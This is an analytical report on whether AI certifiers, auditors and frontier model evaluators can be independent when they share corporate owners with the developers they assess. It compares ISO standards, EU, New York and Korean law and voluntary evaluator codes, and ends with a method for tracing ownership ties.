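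The product standard also requires a mechanism for safeguarding impartiality, such as a committee of interested parties. Its members might include clients, their customers, regulators and consumer groups, and no single interest may dominate. They must have all the information they need, and if top management does not follow their advice, they have the right to inform the authorities or the accreditation body. A consumer group on the committee could therefore report a doubtful certificate for a sister company, though it would have to respect the client's confidentiality.

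The certifier decides whom to invite, which weakens this protection. The standard treats the certifier's own personnel as a single interest but has no such rule for the rest of its corporate group. A committee with one member each from the group's AI laboratory, cloud company and insurance company might appear to represent a manufacturer, a supplier and a customer, though an alert assessor would notice that all three have the same owner. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires even less, since the certifier only has to consult interested parties and can do so without a committee.

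Accreditation bodies also witness audits, meaning they send assessors to watch a certifier's auditors at work. ACCREDIA's list describes extra checks that the International Accreditation Forum agreed in 2010 for certifiers that pay consultants to bring them clients. The certifier must tell the client about the relationship, assess the risks it creates, have its impartiality committee review how it manages those risks, and examine the resulting decisions more closely. The accreditation body may also need to witness more audits. An accreditation body could ask for the same measures when a certifier works for a sister company.

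Witnessing is best at revealing careless auditors. An assessor can see whether the auditors ask for evidence that the AI laboratory follows its own policies, and whether they accept vague answers. But auditors are likely to be more careful when someone is watching, and other people later make the final decision. If the parent company rang one of those people the following week, the assessor would have no way of knowing.

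The most serious sanctions are suspension and withdrawal of accreditation. For example, under Singapore Accreditation Council's *Publication of ISO IEC 17020:2026*, inspection bodies that have not moved to the new inspection standard by 27 March 2029 will lose the right to issue accredited reports and certificates until their suspension ends. A missed deadline is easy to prove, but an accreditation body that suspended a certifier over its owner would have to defend a judgement about risk. Suspension also matters only if customers or the law require accreditation. A certifier can sell certificates without it, and a developer that mainly wants a logo for its website might accept an unaccredited one.

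### What can an accreditation body see?

ACCREDIA acknowledges that its checks on certifiers have limits. Its assessors can look at a certifier's balance sheet, invoices and entry in the company register, and at a database of shareholdings. These records should reveal a majority owner or a large debt to a client, but assessors cannot carry out a full financial investigation. ACCREDIA says it is "almost impossible" to tell from the accounts what some of a certifier's other work is. It also rates its checks on certifiers' shares in their clients as low in effectiveness.

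Individual auditors' shareholdings are even harder to check. ACCREDIA thinks that searching every auditor's records would take an enormous amount of work and achieve little, because an auditor could easily transfer the shares. It relies partly on signed declarations that no conflict exists. This is a serious weakness in AI certification, because many AI experts own shares in developers.

An accreditation body can also ask to see the records of other companies in the certifier's group. Malaysian certifiers must document their related bodies, and Standards Malaysia may follow "carefully limited audit trails" into those bodies' records. It can extend the search if it finds evidence that a certifier has failed to stay impartial, so the deeper investigation comes after something has gone wrong. These checks also work best for companies that the certifier has listed, and a certifier may not know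 that one of its minority shareholders has invested in an AI developer.

The certifier of a sister company will usually know about the connection. ISO/IEC 17065 suggests that certifiers ask each applicant about its place in a larger corporation, and gives a change of ownership as an example of what clients should report. People who rely on the certificate receive much less information. The certificate must show its issuer, its recipient, what it covers and when it took effect, but it need not name the owners of the two companies. The standard lets the organisation behind a certification scheme require further details, so an AI scheme could add the name of any common owner without waiting for ISO to change the rules.

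## Do AI laws require assessors to be outside the developer's group?

Among the main laws on AI systems and online services, only the EU's Digital Services Act clearly requires an assessor to be independent of the whole group around the company it assesses. The EU's AI Act requires independence from the developer and its competitors but does not mention parents or sister companies. New York City's rule on hiring software covers what an auditor owns, and largely ignores who owns the auditor. Korea's AI Basic Act promotes certification without restricting who may own a certifier. (General-purpose AI models come under a separate EU code, and most of the US plans in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) are not yet law.)

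A hypothetical corporate group makes the laws easier to compare. In this group, a holding company wholly owns both an AI developer and an assessor. The holding company has no other business, and the assessor holds no shares in the developer.

### Which systems need an outside assessor in the EU?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most demanding rules for high-risk systems, such as software that recognises faces or ranks job applicants. Someone must check such a system against these rules before the developer puts it on the market. Article 43 often lets the developer do this itself, but in other cases it requires a notified body, which is an assessor that a member state has designated.

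| High-risk system | Who assesses it? | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer if it has fully applied the official standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, education, credit, policing and other sensitive uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

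The choice in the first row comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. This choice may not help developers much at first, because the official standards are late. A developer that wants to launch a biometric system before the standards are published will normally need a notified body.

The procedure for the sensitive uses in the second row involves no notified body, according to the text on SpringLex. The assessor in the invented group could therefore examine its sister company's hiring software without breaking the Act's independence rules, which bind only notified bodies. Its report would have no special legal status, but a customer might not realise that. VDE, a German engineering association, points out that the Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses if developers have not applied official standards.

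The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also confirmed that a developer who lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling that system without a new certificate until its design changes significantly. A biometric system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without an outside assessment. Developers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

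The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, so member states can already designate these bodies. DEKRA announced that it was the first organisation accredited to assess biometric systems under the Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* describes the accreditation as official authorisation, but DEKRA also needs a member state to designate it as a notified body and inform the Commission.

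### Whom must a notified body be independent of?

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, requires a notified body to be independent of:

- the provider, meaning the developer whose system it assesses
- any other operator with an economic interest in that system
- any competitor of the provider.

The notified body, its top managers and its assessment staff also must not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI. They must not do any work, such as consultancy, that might conflict with their independence of judgement.

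A developer's own subsidiary fails the Act's test because it is not independent of the provider. The Act is therefore stricter about parent companies than the product certification standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

The sister company is a harder case, because the holding company controls it and the developer does not. The holding company has the largest economic interest in the system, but the Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that only holds shares is none of these, so Article 31 does not expressly require independence from it.

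If the holding company also sold the developer's system to customers, it would be a distributor, and an assessor under its control could not be independent of it. The group could avoid this by moving the sales contracts to another subsidiary.

The clause on competitors deals with an owner that wants a harsh verdict on a rival. If a developer bought a notified body, the body could assess neither the developer nor its competitors. It would lose most of its work in that market, so the developer would have little reason to buy it. The clause is less clear about minority stakes, because Article 31 sets no percentage threshold. For example, if Scale AI became a notified body, an authority would have to decide whether Meta's non-voting 49 per cent stake disqualified Scale from assessing Meta's competitors.

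Article 33 covers a notified body's subsidiaries, but not its parent or sister companies. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 33 Subsidiaries of Notified Bodies and Subcontracting*, a notified body that passes work to a subsidiary or subcontractor must ensure that this company also meets Article 31. The notified body needs the developer's agreement and remains fully responsible for the work. These rules are another improvement on ISO/IEC 17065, which lets a certifier rely on tests from the client's own laboratory.

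Article 33 also requires the notified body to publish a list of its subsidiaries, but not of its parent or sister companies. A customer could not learn from the list that the body's owner also controls an AI developer.

### Does Article 31 exclude sister companies by interpretation?

An authority would have good arguments for rejecting the sister company. The more important one comes from Article 31, which requires an organisational structure that ensures confidence in a notified body's results. It is hard to have such confidence in an assessor whose owner profits from a pass. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 126* also includes "absence of conflicts of interests" among the requirements for notified bodies, but recitals help courts to interpret EU law and cannot create duties by themselves.

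The group's lawyers could reply that lawmakers knew how to write a rule about corporate groups and did not write one here. The 2026 regulation contains two such rules. It gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, sole charge of certain systems if the system and the general-purpose model beneath it come from "the same undertaking". It also lets small firms use a simplified quality system, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises, which generally means no ties of 25 per cent or more. The independence clause for notified bodies, however, has no ownership test.

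This reply has some force because the same regulation changed how notified bodies apply for designation, so lawmakers had an obvious chance to add a group test. But the regulation was meant to simplify the Act, so the lack of a group test is weak evidence of what lawmakers thought about common ownership. Article 31 is probably best read as excluding the sister company in the invented group, though it doesn't say so expressly.

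Each member state designates its own notified bodies, and they can interpret the rules differently. One authority might refuse the sister company, while another might accept it with separate managers and a promise of non-interference. A body designated in one country can assess systems for the whole EU market, so the group could apply to the more lenient authority. The Commission can investigate doubts about a body's independence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*, but someone has to raise the doubt first. A document on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange documents, lists planned guidelines on designating assessors under the Act. Those guidelines would be a sensible place to settle whether a sister company can qualify.

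Some developers will not be able to choose their assessor. If the AI Office supervises a high-risk system that needs outside assessment, such as an emotion recognition system built on the developer's own general-purpose model, the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can pick a body outside the developer's group and withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but it can't threaten to hire a different body next time.

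### The medical device rules cover the whole organisation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has a clause on groups that the AI Act lacks. A notified body that is part of a larger organisation must document its relationship with that organisation, as well as the organisation's activities, structure and governance. The independence requirements also apply to the larger organisation.

Suppose the developer in the invented group makes software that detects tumours, and the assessor is a notified body for medical devices. The larger organisation includes the holding company, which owns the manufacturer and so cannot be independent of it. The wording therefore excludes the assessor, and nobody has to show that the holding company has interfered. The authority also learns about the group from the notified body's own documents before deciding whether to designate the body.

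Medical AI will keep this protection under the AI Act, because its developers follow the procedure in the medical device rules. Existing notified bodies for medical devices may also assess compliance with the AI requirements if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Other products follow their own laws, and the law on pressure equipment sometimes lets a group use its own user inspectorate.

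The EU has an explicit rule on corporate groups for software that reads X-rays but not for software that recognises faces. The difference is hard to justify by risk, since a wrongful arrest can also do serious harm, and the owner has the same incentive to see the product pass. Copying the medical device clause into Article 31 would have removed most of the doubt about sister companies.

### How does the Digital Services Act reach groups?

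The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under the 2026 regulation, these audits and the company's own risk assessment are the starting point for assessing any AI system built into such a service.

Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the auditor to be independent of the provider "and any legal person connected to that provider", and to have no conflict of interest with any of them. This excludes the sister company. If the developer in the invented group ran a large search engine, the holding company would be a legal person connected to it. Because the holding company also controls the auditor, the auditor would not be independent of a connected company and could not do the audit.

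The AI Act's narrow definition of an operator does not limit the Digital Services Act's independence rule, which covers any company connected to the platform, whether or not that company makes, sells or uses anything. An auditor also may not have sold related non-audit services to the platform or any connected company in the 12 months before the audit, so a consultancy contract with the platform's parent can disqualify it.

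The Act does not define "connected". Parents, subsidiaries and sister companies surely qualify, but a shareholder with 15 per cent or a major lender might not. A founder who personally owned both the platform and its auditor would not be a "legal person", since the term refers to organisations. But the auditor would itself be a legal person connected to the platform through the founder, and it could hardly meet a requirement to be independent of itself.

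Checking is the weaker part of the scheme. Under the Commission's detailed audit rules, on EUR-Lex, the platform should verify the auditor's independence before hiring it, including by looking at contracts between the auditor and companies connected to the platform. The platform is well placed to find such ties because it knows its own group better than any outsider, but it may also be happy to have a friendly auditor. The Commission does at least receive the audit report and can ask about the auditor's owner.

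### What counts as a financial interest in New York?

The EU lets developers assess their own hiring software, but New York City requires an independent bias audit. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers must have the tool audited every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

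The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares the rates. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so an affiliated auditor cannot, strictly speaking, issue a false pass. But it could make the tool look fairer than it is, for example by choosing data in which the groups' selection rates are closer.

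The city's first draft of the detailed rules disqualified people who had used or developed the tool. This left employers unsure whether a colleague who had not worked on the tool could audit it, according to Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits. The final rules require an auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". As the National Law Review reports, they also disqualify anyone who:

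- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

Shares in the vendor are a direct interest. An investment in a fund that owns such shares is an indirect interest, and it disqualifies the auditor only if it is material. If an audit firm worth $50 million has $5 million in a fund that keeps 2 per cent of its money in the vendor, the firm's indirect interest is $100,000. That is 0.2 per cent of the firm's value, which is probably immaterial.

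The rule works well for investments the auditor has made, but poorly for investments in the auditor. In the invented group, the holding company has an interest in the vendor, while the auditor itself owns nothing. Even a vendor that bought its own auditor could argue that the list does not cover the purchase, because a subsidiary normally owns no shares in its parent.

The rule can be read more strictly. If the auditor's bonuses or funding depend on the group's profits, the auditor may have a material indirect interest in the vendor. The rule also defines an independent auditor as a "person or group". "Group" could mean a corporate group, which would make the vendor part of the auditor, but it more naturally means a team of people. The general requirement of impartial judgement is a firmer basis for excluding a sister company, though the city would then have to argue about the auditor's state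 of mind instead of its ownership. US rules for financial auditors use the same phrase about direct and material indirect interests, but they avoid much of this difficulty by treating many affiliates of the audited company as part of the client.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on the New York scheme and found wide disagreement about what makes an auditor legitimate.

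Enforcement has also been weak. The city's consumer protection agency examined 32 companies and found one compliance problem, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The State Comptroller's team looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. These figures do not show how many auditors had ownership ties. But finding an auditor's owner takes more work than checking an employer's website for an audit summary, so an agency that overlooks missing summaries seems unlikely to find ownership ties.

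The market is also concentrated. AI Audits USA cites a study in which Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced about a fifth of the published audit reports, and BABL AI about 16 per cent. If a software vendor bought one of the two largest firms, it would own the auditor that produces about a fifth of the reports, and the rule's list of disqualifying ties would not clearly prevent that auditor from auditing the vendor's tools.

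### Who certifies AI in Korea?

Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. KLRI, a Korean legal research institute, translates the title of Article 30 as "Support for verification and certification of safety and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes an approach that supports self-verification and certification by AI organisations.

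Certification is voluntary under the Act, but the government can support certification schemes, for instance by paying for research and test equipment. Companies should try to have high-impact AI, in fields such as health care or hiring, certified before they offer it. Public bodies that want to use such AI should give priority to certified products, so a certificate can be worth a lot to a company that sells to the state.

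One of the certifiers is the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), an industry standards body that runs a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI. Its members include Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics and SK Telecom. None of them owns TTA, so if it certified a Samsung product, it would not be certifying a sister company's work. But members pay fees to TTA, help write its standards and may want its certificates too. The EU's 2008 template for product laws allows assessors that belong to industry associations, but only if they can show that they are independent and have no conflict of interest.

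Article 30 of the Korean Act has no comparable condition and does not address group ties. A chaebol could set up a certifier and have it approve another group company's AI without violating the article. An accredited certifier would still have to follow the international standards, which leave the sister-company case to a risk analysis. Korean law is stricter about who may own a credit rating agency.

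A light rule makes some sense for a voluntary certificate, because a company can sell its AI without one and buyers can ignore it. The argument is weaker where public bodies give certified products priority. A chaebol with its own certifier could then gain an advantage over a smaller competitor that had to convince an outside certifier.

### The same group under each law

The table assumes that the holding company only holds shares, and that the assessor meets every requirement unrelated to ownership.

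| Law and subject | May the assessor judge its sister company? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hiring software | Yes, but its report has no special legal status | The developer may assess the system itself |
| EU AI Act, biometric system that needs a notified body | Probably not | "Independent" can cover common ownership, but the text does not mention it |
| EU medical device rules, diagnostic software | No | The independence requirements also apply to the assessor's larger organisation |
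| EU Digital Services Act, very large search engine | No | The auditor must be independent of every legal person connected to the provider |
| New York City Local Law 144, hiring software | Unclear | The list of financial interests covers what the auditor owns, and the general test of impartiality leaves room for argument |
| Korea's AI Basic Act, voluntary certificate | Yes | Article 30 sets no condition on ownership |

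## What ownership ties do the rules for frontier model evaluators allow?

Frontier model evaluators test the most capable general-purpose models or examine the safety practices of the companies that build them. The rules on their independence are mostly voluntary or still in draft. Several restrict a developer's control over its evaluator, but few clearly cover cases where one parent company owns both. The main exception is a draft EU procedure that checks for shared ownership, but only among experts the European Commission appoints.

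The comparison of AI laws used an invented group in which one holding company owns both an AI developer and an assessor and does nothing else. The same group can test the rules for frontier model evaluators, this time with the assessor evaluating the developer's frontier model.

### Is a sister company an "independent external" evaluator?

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: a company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should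 police themselves.

The text in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) requires a company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" for the third layer. "External" rules out a department of the developer, since internal teams have their own layer. A subsidiary is a separate company, but it is hardly independent if it takes orders from the developer. The sister company in the invented group has a stronger claim to qualify, because it is outside the developer and the developer doesn't control it.

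Two hypothetical examples show how this question could arise in practice. Google signed the accord. If its parent company, Alphabet, set up an evaluation company, Google could describe that company as both external and independent. Meta, another signatory, could hire Scale AI, in which it holds a non-voting 49 per cent stake, without clearly breaking its promise.

Desai, whose firm sells assessments of this kind, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She worries about an evaluator that helped design the controls it reviews, or one that agrees to a narrow scope. Common ownership of the evaluator and the developer could cause both problems.

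OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He objects to their access, because Sam Altman had promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would see as much as employees do. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has invested in one of the four assessors, Goodfire. If OpenAI's reading is right, the accord allows a competitor to hold a stake in an evaluator, at least when other evaluators are also at work.

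The signatories have little time to consider who owns their auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, and they aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by then. A company may therefore choose its auditor a month before the committee first meets, although the committee is the natural body to check who owns the auditor. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

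### What would independence from the whole industry mean?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation for an outside assessment within a year of enactment, and again every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, would grant the licences. The discussion draft, dated 2 June 2026, comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It has no bill number, and a member will have to introduce it again if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

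To get a licence, an applicant would have to show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This test is broader than independence from the developer under review, because it also covers ties to that developer's competitors. The assessor in the invented group should fail it, since its owner's only other business is an AI developer.

But the draft does not define the industry. It might include a conglomerate with one AI laboratory among fifty businesses, a chipmaker such as Nvidia, or a fund with a tenth of its money in AI. Taken literally, the test would exclude every verifier, because developers pay for the audits. That may be why another clause requires only "adequate independence".

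The centre's director would settle such questions by regulation. The regulations must cover conflicts of interest and require verifiers to report their funding sources and revenue and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The draft does not expressly require a list of owners, and funding records are a poor substitute. They would show an investor who puts new money into a verifier, but might miss a company that buys the verifier from its founders, because that money goes to the founders. The regulations would need to require verifiers to disclose their shareholders as well.

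The draft already defines a term that could help, "affiliate", based on control, including common control. It uses the term to add up revenue, so a company counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A laboratory that earned $40 million would qualify if its affiliates earned $600 million, even though its own revenue is below the $50 million threshold for an ordinary frontier developer. A conglomerate therefore can't avoid the audits by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the licensing conditions don't use the term, so nothing equally explicit stops the conglomerate from putting its verifier in another subsidiary.

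The definition would also need correcting before it could be used for this purpose. It covers only control "through an intermediary", whereas US securities law also covers direct control. Read literally, it would exclude a parent that holds a subsidiary's shares directly. This looks like a drafting error, but if it were carried into a licensing rule, a corporate group could use it to keep its verifier.

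Other parts of the draft are strong. The director must revoke a licence if a material change compromises the verifier's independence from the industry. A takeover by a developer would presumably count as such a change. The partner in charge of each audit must certify that the verifier is free from conflicts of interest, which gives at least one named person a reason to ask about its owners. The developer must also give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. This access weakens the main argument for affiliated assessors, that outsiders see too little.

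The ownership rules depend on a centre that would close three years after the Act took effect unless Congress renewed it. The first audits would be due after one year, so the rules might apply to only four or five rounds.

### Scores for some EU evaluators, an ownership test for others

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose models calls for independent external evaluators in some cases where a model poses systemic risk, meaning it is very capable and could cause large-scale harm. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

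The European Commission's AI Office wants to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from "the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence". The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

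The words "the provider's" leave the same doubt about sister companies as the AI Act's rule for notified bodies, because in the invented group the holding company, not the provider, has influence over the evaluator.

Ownership ties vary in strength, and a score can reflect this better than a ban can. A 2 per cent stake and a 49 per cent stake can receive different scores, and an investor gains little by staying just below a threshold. But a good score for expertise could make up for a bad one for independence. Suppose an evaluator can earn ten points for each and needs 12 in total. A sister company with nine points for expertise and three for independence would qualify, while an unaffiliated newcomer with four and seven would not. Requiring at least four points for independence would exclude the sister company.

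These criteria do not apply to everyone who evaluates models under the AI Act. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out its own evaluations under Article 92. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded these experts from the workshop's subject. They come under separate draft rules, on which the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, commented in April. The draft would test whether experts shared ownership, governance or management with the developer over 12 months.

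This test fits the sister company much better. The holding company owns both the developer and the evaluator, so the two have shared ownership even if they have no dealings with each other. The 12-month period would also stop the group from selling the evaluator and having it appointed soon after.

The Future of Life Institute nevertheless considers the criteria narrow. An expert could pass a test limited to these three ties and still earn most of their income from the developer. The institute is more positive about the draft's provisions on access, which would let the Commission's experts see a model's weights and infrastructure and have every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

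A test for shared ownership would be at least as useful for evaluators hired by developers as for experts chosen by the Commission, because a developer has a financial interest in a pass and the Commission does not. The experts' findings can lead to enforcement, which is some reason to be stricter with them.

### Control by a competitor or a parent

The AI Evaluator Forum's code, AEF-1, is more specific than the accord. Evaluators complete its checklist for a particular evaluation and can publish the answers with their report. AEF-1 requires that the system provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings.

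"System provider" ordinarily means the company that supplies the model. Unless the term also covers the rest of the corporate group, the evaluator in the hypothetical group passes the control test, because the holding company controls it rather than the provider. The evaluator would still have to disclose the common owner in its report as a potential conflict, but the evaluation could go ahead.

The verb "exercise" creates a second difficulty, because a company can have control without exercising it. Suppose a developer buys an evaluator, keeps the existing directors and gives them no instructions. The developer could claim that it did not exercise control during the evaluation, although everyone at the evaluator would know that it could replace the directors the following month. "Did not have control" would be a stricter test and easier for outsiders to check.

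Bak-Coleman objects instead that the ban covers the developer under review but not its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaking this rule. As with Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, the code would only require disclosure. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their treatment guidelines. They count a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Similarly, an AI evaluator that has money from a competitor could run the tests while someone else drew the conclusions.

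Bak-Coleman also gives an invented example in which a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister and gives her his shares. He then starts an evaluation organisation with money from a charity funded by their father, who has invested in the company. No specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal these ties. However, the code's general duty to disclose potential conflicts should cover them, so the example mainly shows that a dishonest or careless evaluator could leave them out without lying on the checklist.

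The same problem has come up with jobs. AEF-1's employment question covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, not recent jobs or pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market flotation, the answer to the employment question was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. That is to its credit, but the checklist's question still needs fixing.

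People involved in the Forum had pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after an earlier post about its funding, which led to this criticism. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter, had already partly answered it by calling for evaluators that are not "owned or governed by frontier AI companies". The plural "companies" covers competitors as well as the developer under review. The letter also opposes other significant commercial business between the two sides and any reward that depends on the findings. Meta's long-standing purchases of data from Scale AI would probably break the condition on commercial business, whatever the status of its shares.

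More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several people who run or work for evaluators. The letter is not binding. It applies to embedded evaluators, who would get access like that of senior staff. It does not make clear whether a developer's parent company or owner counts as a frontier AI company. Most people would say Alphabet does, but a family holding company, or a founder who personally owned both the developer and the evaluator, might not. "Owned" is also unclear, since it could mean wholly, mostly or partly owned.

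Developers can also set rules for themselves. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule does not cover a developer's shares in an evaluator. If Anthropic bought a tenth of a firm that assessed its models, the firm would break the rules only if the investment made it financially or operationally dependent on Anthropic. Many start-ups would struggle to deny that they depended on a large investor.

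The table applies the three sets of rules to the most important ties. It assumes that "system provider" means only the developer, and that nobody can show dependence except where noted.

| Tie | AEF-1 | Forum's letter | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the evaluator and directs it | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed, because the evaluator depends on the developer |
| The developer owns the evaluator but leaves it alone | Unclear, because of the word "exercise" | Not allowed | Depends on whether the evaluator needs the developer's money or services |
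| A holding company owns both | Allowed with disclosure | Unclear, unless the holding company is itself a frontier AI company | Allowed |
| A competitor controls the evaluator | Allowed with disclosure | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A competitor owns a small stake in the evaluator | Allowed with disclosure | Unclear, because of the word "owned" | Allowed |
| The evaluator owns shares in the developer | Allowed with disclosure | The evaluator must disclose and reduce the conflict | Not allowed |

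Anthropic's rule and AEF-1 are strict about different ties, so an evaluator that followed both would avoid more conflicts than one that followed only one of them. Neither would stop a holding company from controlling both the evaluator and the system provider. Adding one question about such shared control to AEF-1's checklist would at least help disclose that tie to every reader.

### What auditors own, and who owns them

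Brundage and colleagues recommend the most detailed set of safeguards, but these are not a code that anyone can sign. Their limits on auditors' shares in the audited company cover only personal holdings. In the hypothetical group, every auditor could own no shares and still work for a firm whose owner profits if the developer passes.

Their other conditions come closer to addressing ownership. They want auditors to be "free from commercial or political influence", which a firm under the holding company's control could hardly claim to be. They would require disclosure of financial relationships, which should reveal the common parent. They also want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. This makes sense when auditors compete for a developer's business, but a developer with an auditor in its own group has no need to shop around.

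Four proposed assurance levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

The levels mainly describe how well an auditor can check the developer's claims, but readers also need a reason to trust the auditor. A sister company might reach the second level sooner than an outsider because it has easier access. A high level on the front page of its report could then reassure readers for the wrong reason. Printing the names of the auditor's controlling owners beside the level would make this mistake less likely.

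Someone also has to enforce the conditions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could punish auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. It could also turn the broad phrase about commercial influence into a rule on parents and sister companies. But it would face a conflict of interest, because the people who know enough to run it mostly come from developers and evaluators. The proposal has the same difficulty, since its contributors include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although the listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

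Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors, because few organisations have all the expertise that a full audit needs. This could create a new gap, since an auditor with no ties to the developer might pass the biological or cybersecurity tests to a specialist laboratory in the developer's group. The auditor's name would be on the report, but the most sensitive results would come from the developer's sister company. The EU's AI Act avoids this for notified bodies by requiring their subcontractors to meet the same conditions. A rule for frontier auditors would need a similar clause that names the developer's owner as well as the developer.

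## How can ownership ties be traced, and which safeguards work?

Anyone who plans to rely on an assessor's report can first check who owns the assessor. The check shows each owner's share of the assessor's profits and share of its votes, as well as looser ties such as loans and shared directors. Deciding what to do about these ties is harder, because rules in other industries treat the same shares in opposite ways. Codes for AI evaluators rely heavily on disclosure, which has performed poorly in experiments.

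### How to trace the owners

1. List the shareholders of the assessor and of the developer, then the shareholders of those companies, and continue until each chain ends in a person, a state or a company without a large shareholder.
2. Multiply the percentages along each chain from an owner to the assessor, and add the chains together. This gives the owner's cash-flow share.
3. Add up the votes. If the owner controls a company along the way, count all of that company's votes. Otherwise count none of them.
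4. Look for control without a majority, such as a right to appoint directors, a veto over the budget or a loan that the assessor could not repay.
5. List the directors, senior managers, lenders and investors that the two companies share, including people who recently moved from one to the other.
6. Repeat the check before each new assessment and whenever either company changes hands.

A group's consolidated accounts, which combine a parent with the companies it controls, are a good place to start. Under US guidance that PwC (2001) reproduces, every company in these accounts counts as part of the audit client or as its affiliate. But consolidated accounts leave out minority stakes in the assessor, and a company register may list only a nominee who holds shares for someone else. The assessor can fill many of these gaps by signing a statement of its ultimate owners, and customers should be wary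 of an assessor that refuses.

Profits and votes need separate figures because they can differ widely, as Meta's non-voting stake in Scale AI shows.

Companies that own shares in one another create loops. Suppose a family owns 40 per cent of A, A owns 30 per cent of B, and B owns 10 per cent of A. The direct chain gives the family 0.40 × 0.30 = 12 per cent of B. But B also owns part of A, so each trip round the loop adds 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 per cent of the previous amount. The total is 12 / (1 − 0.03), or about 12.4 per cent. The correction is small here, but it can be large in a dense network of cross-shareholdings.

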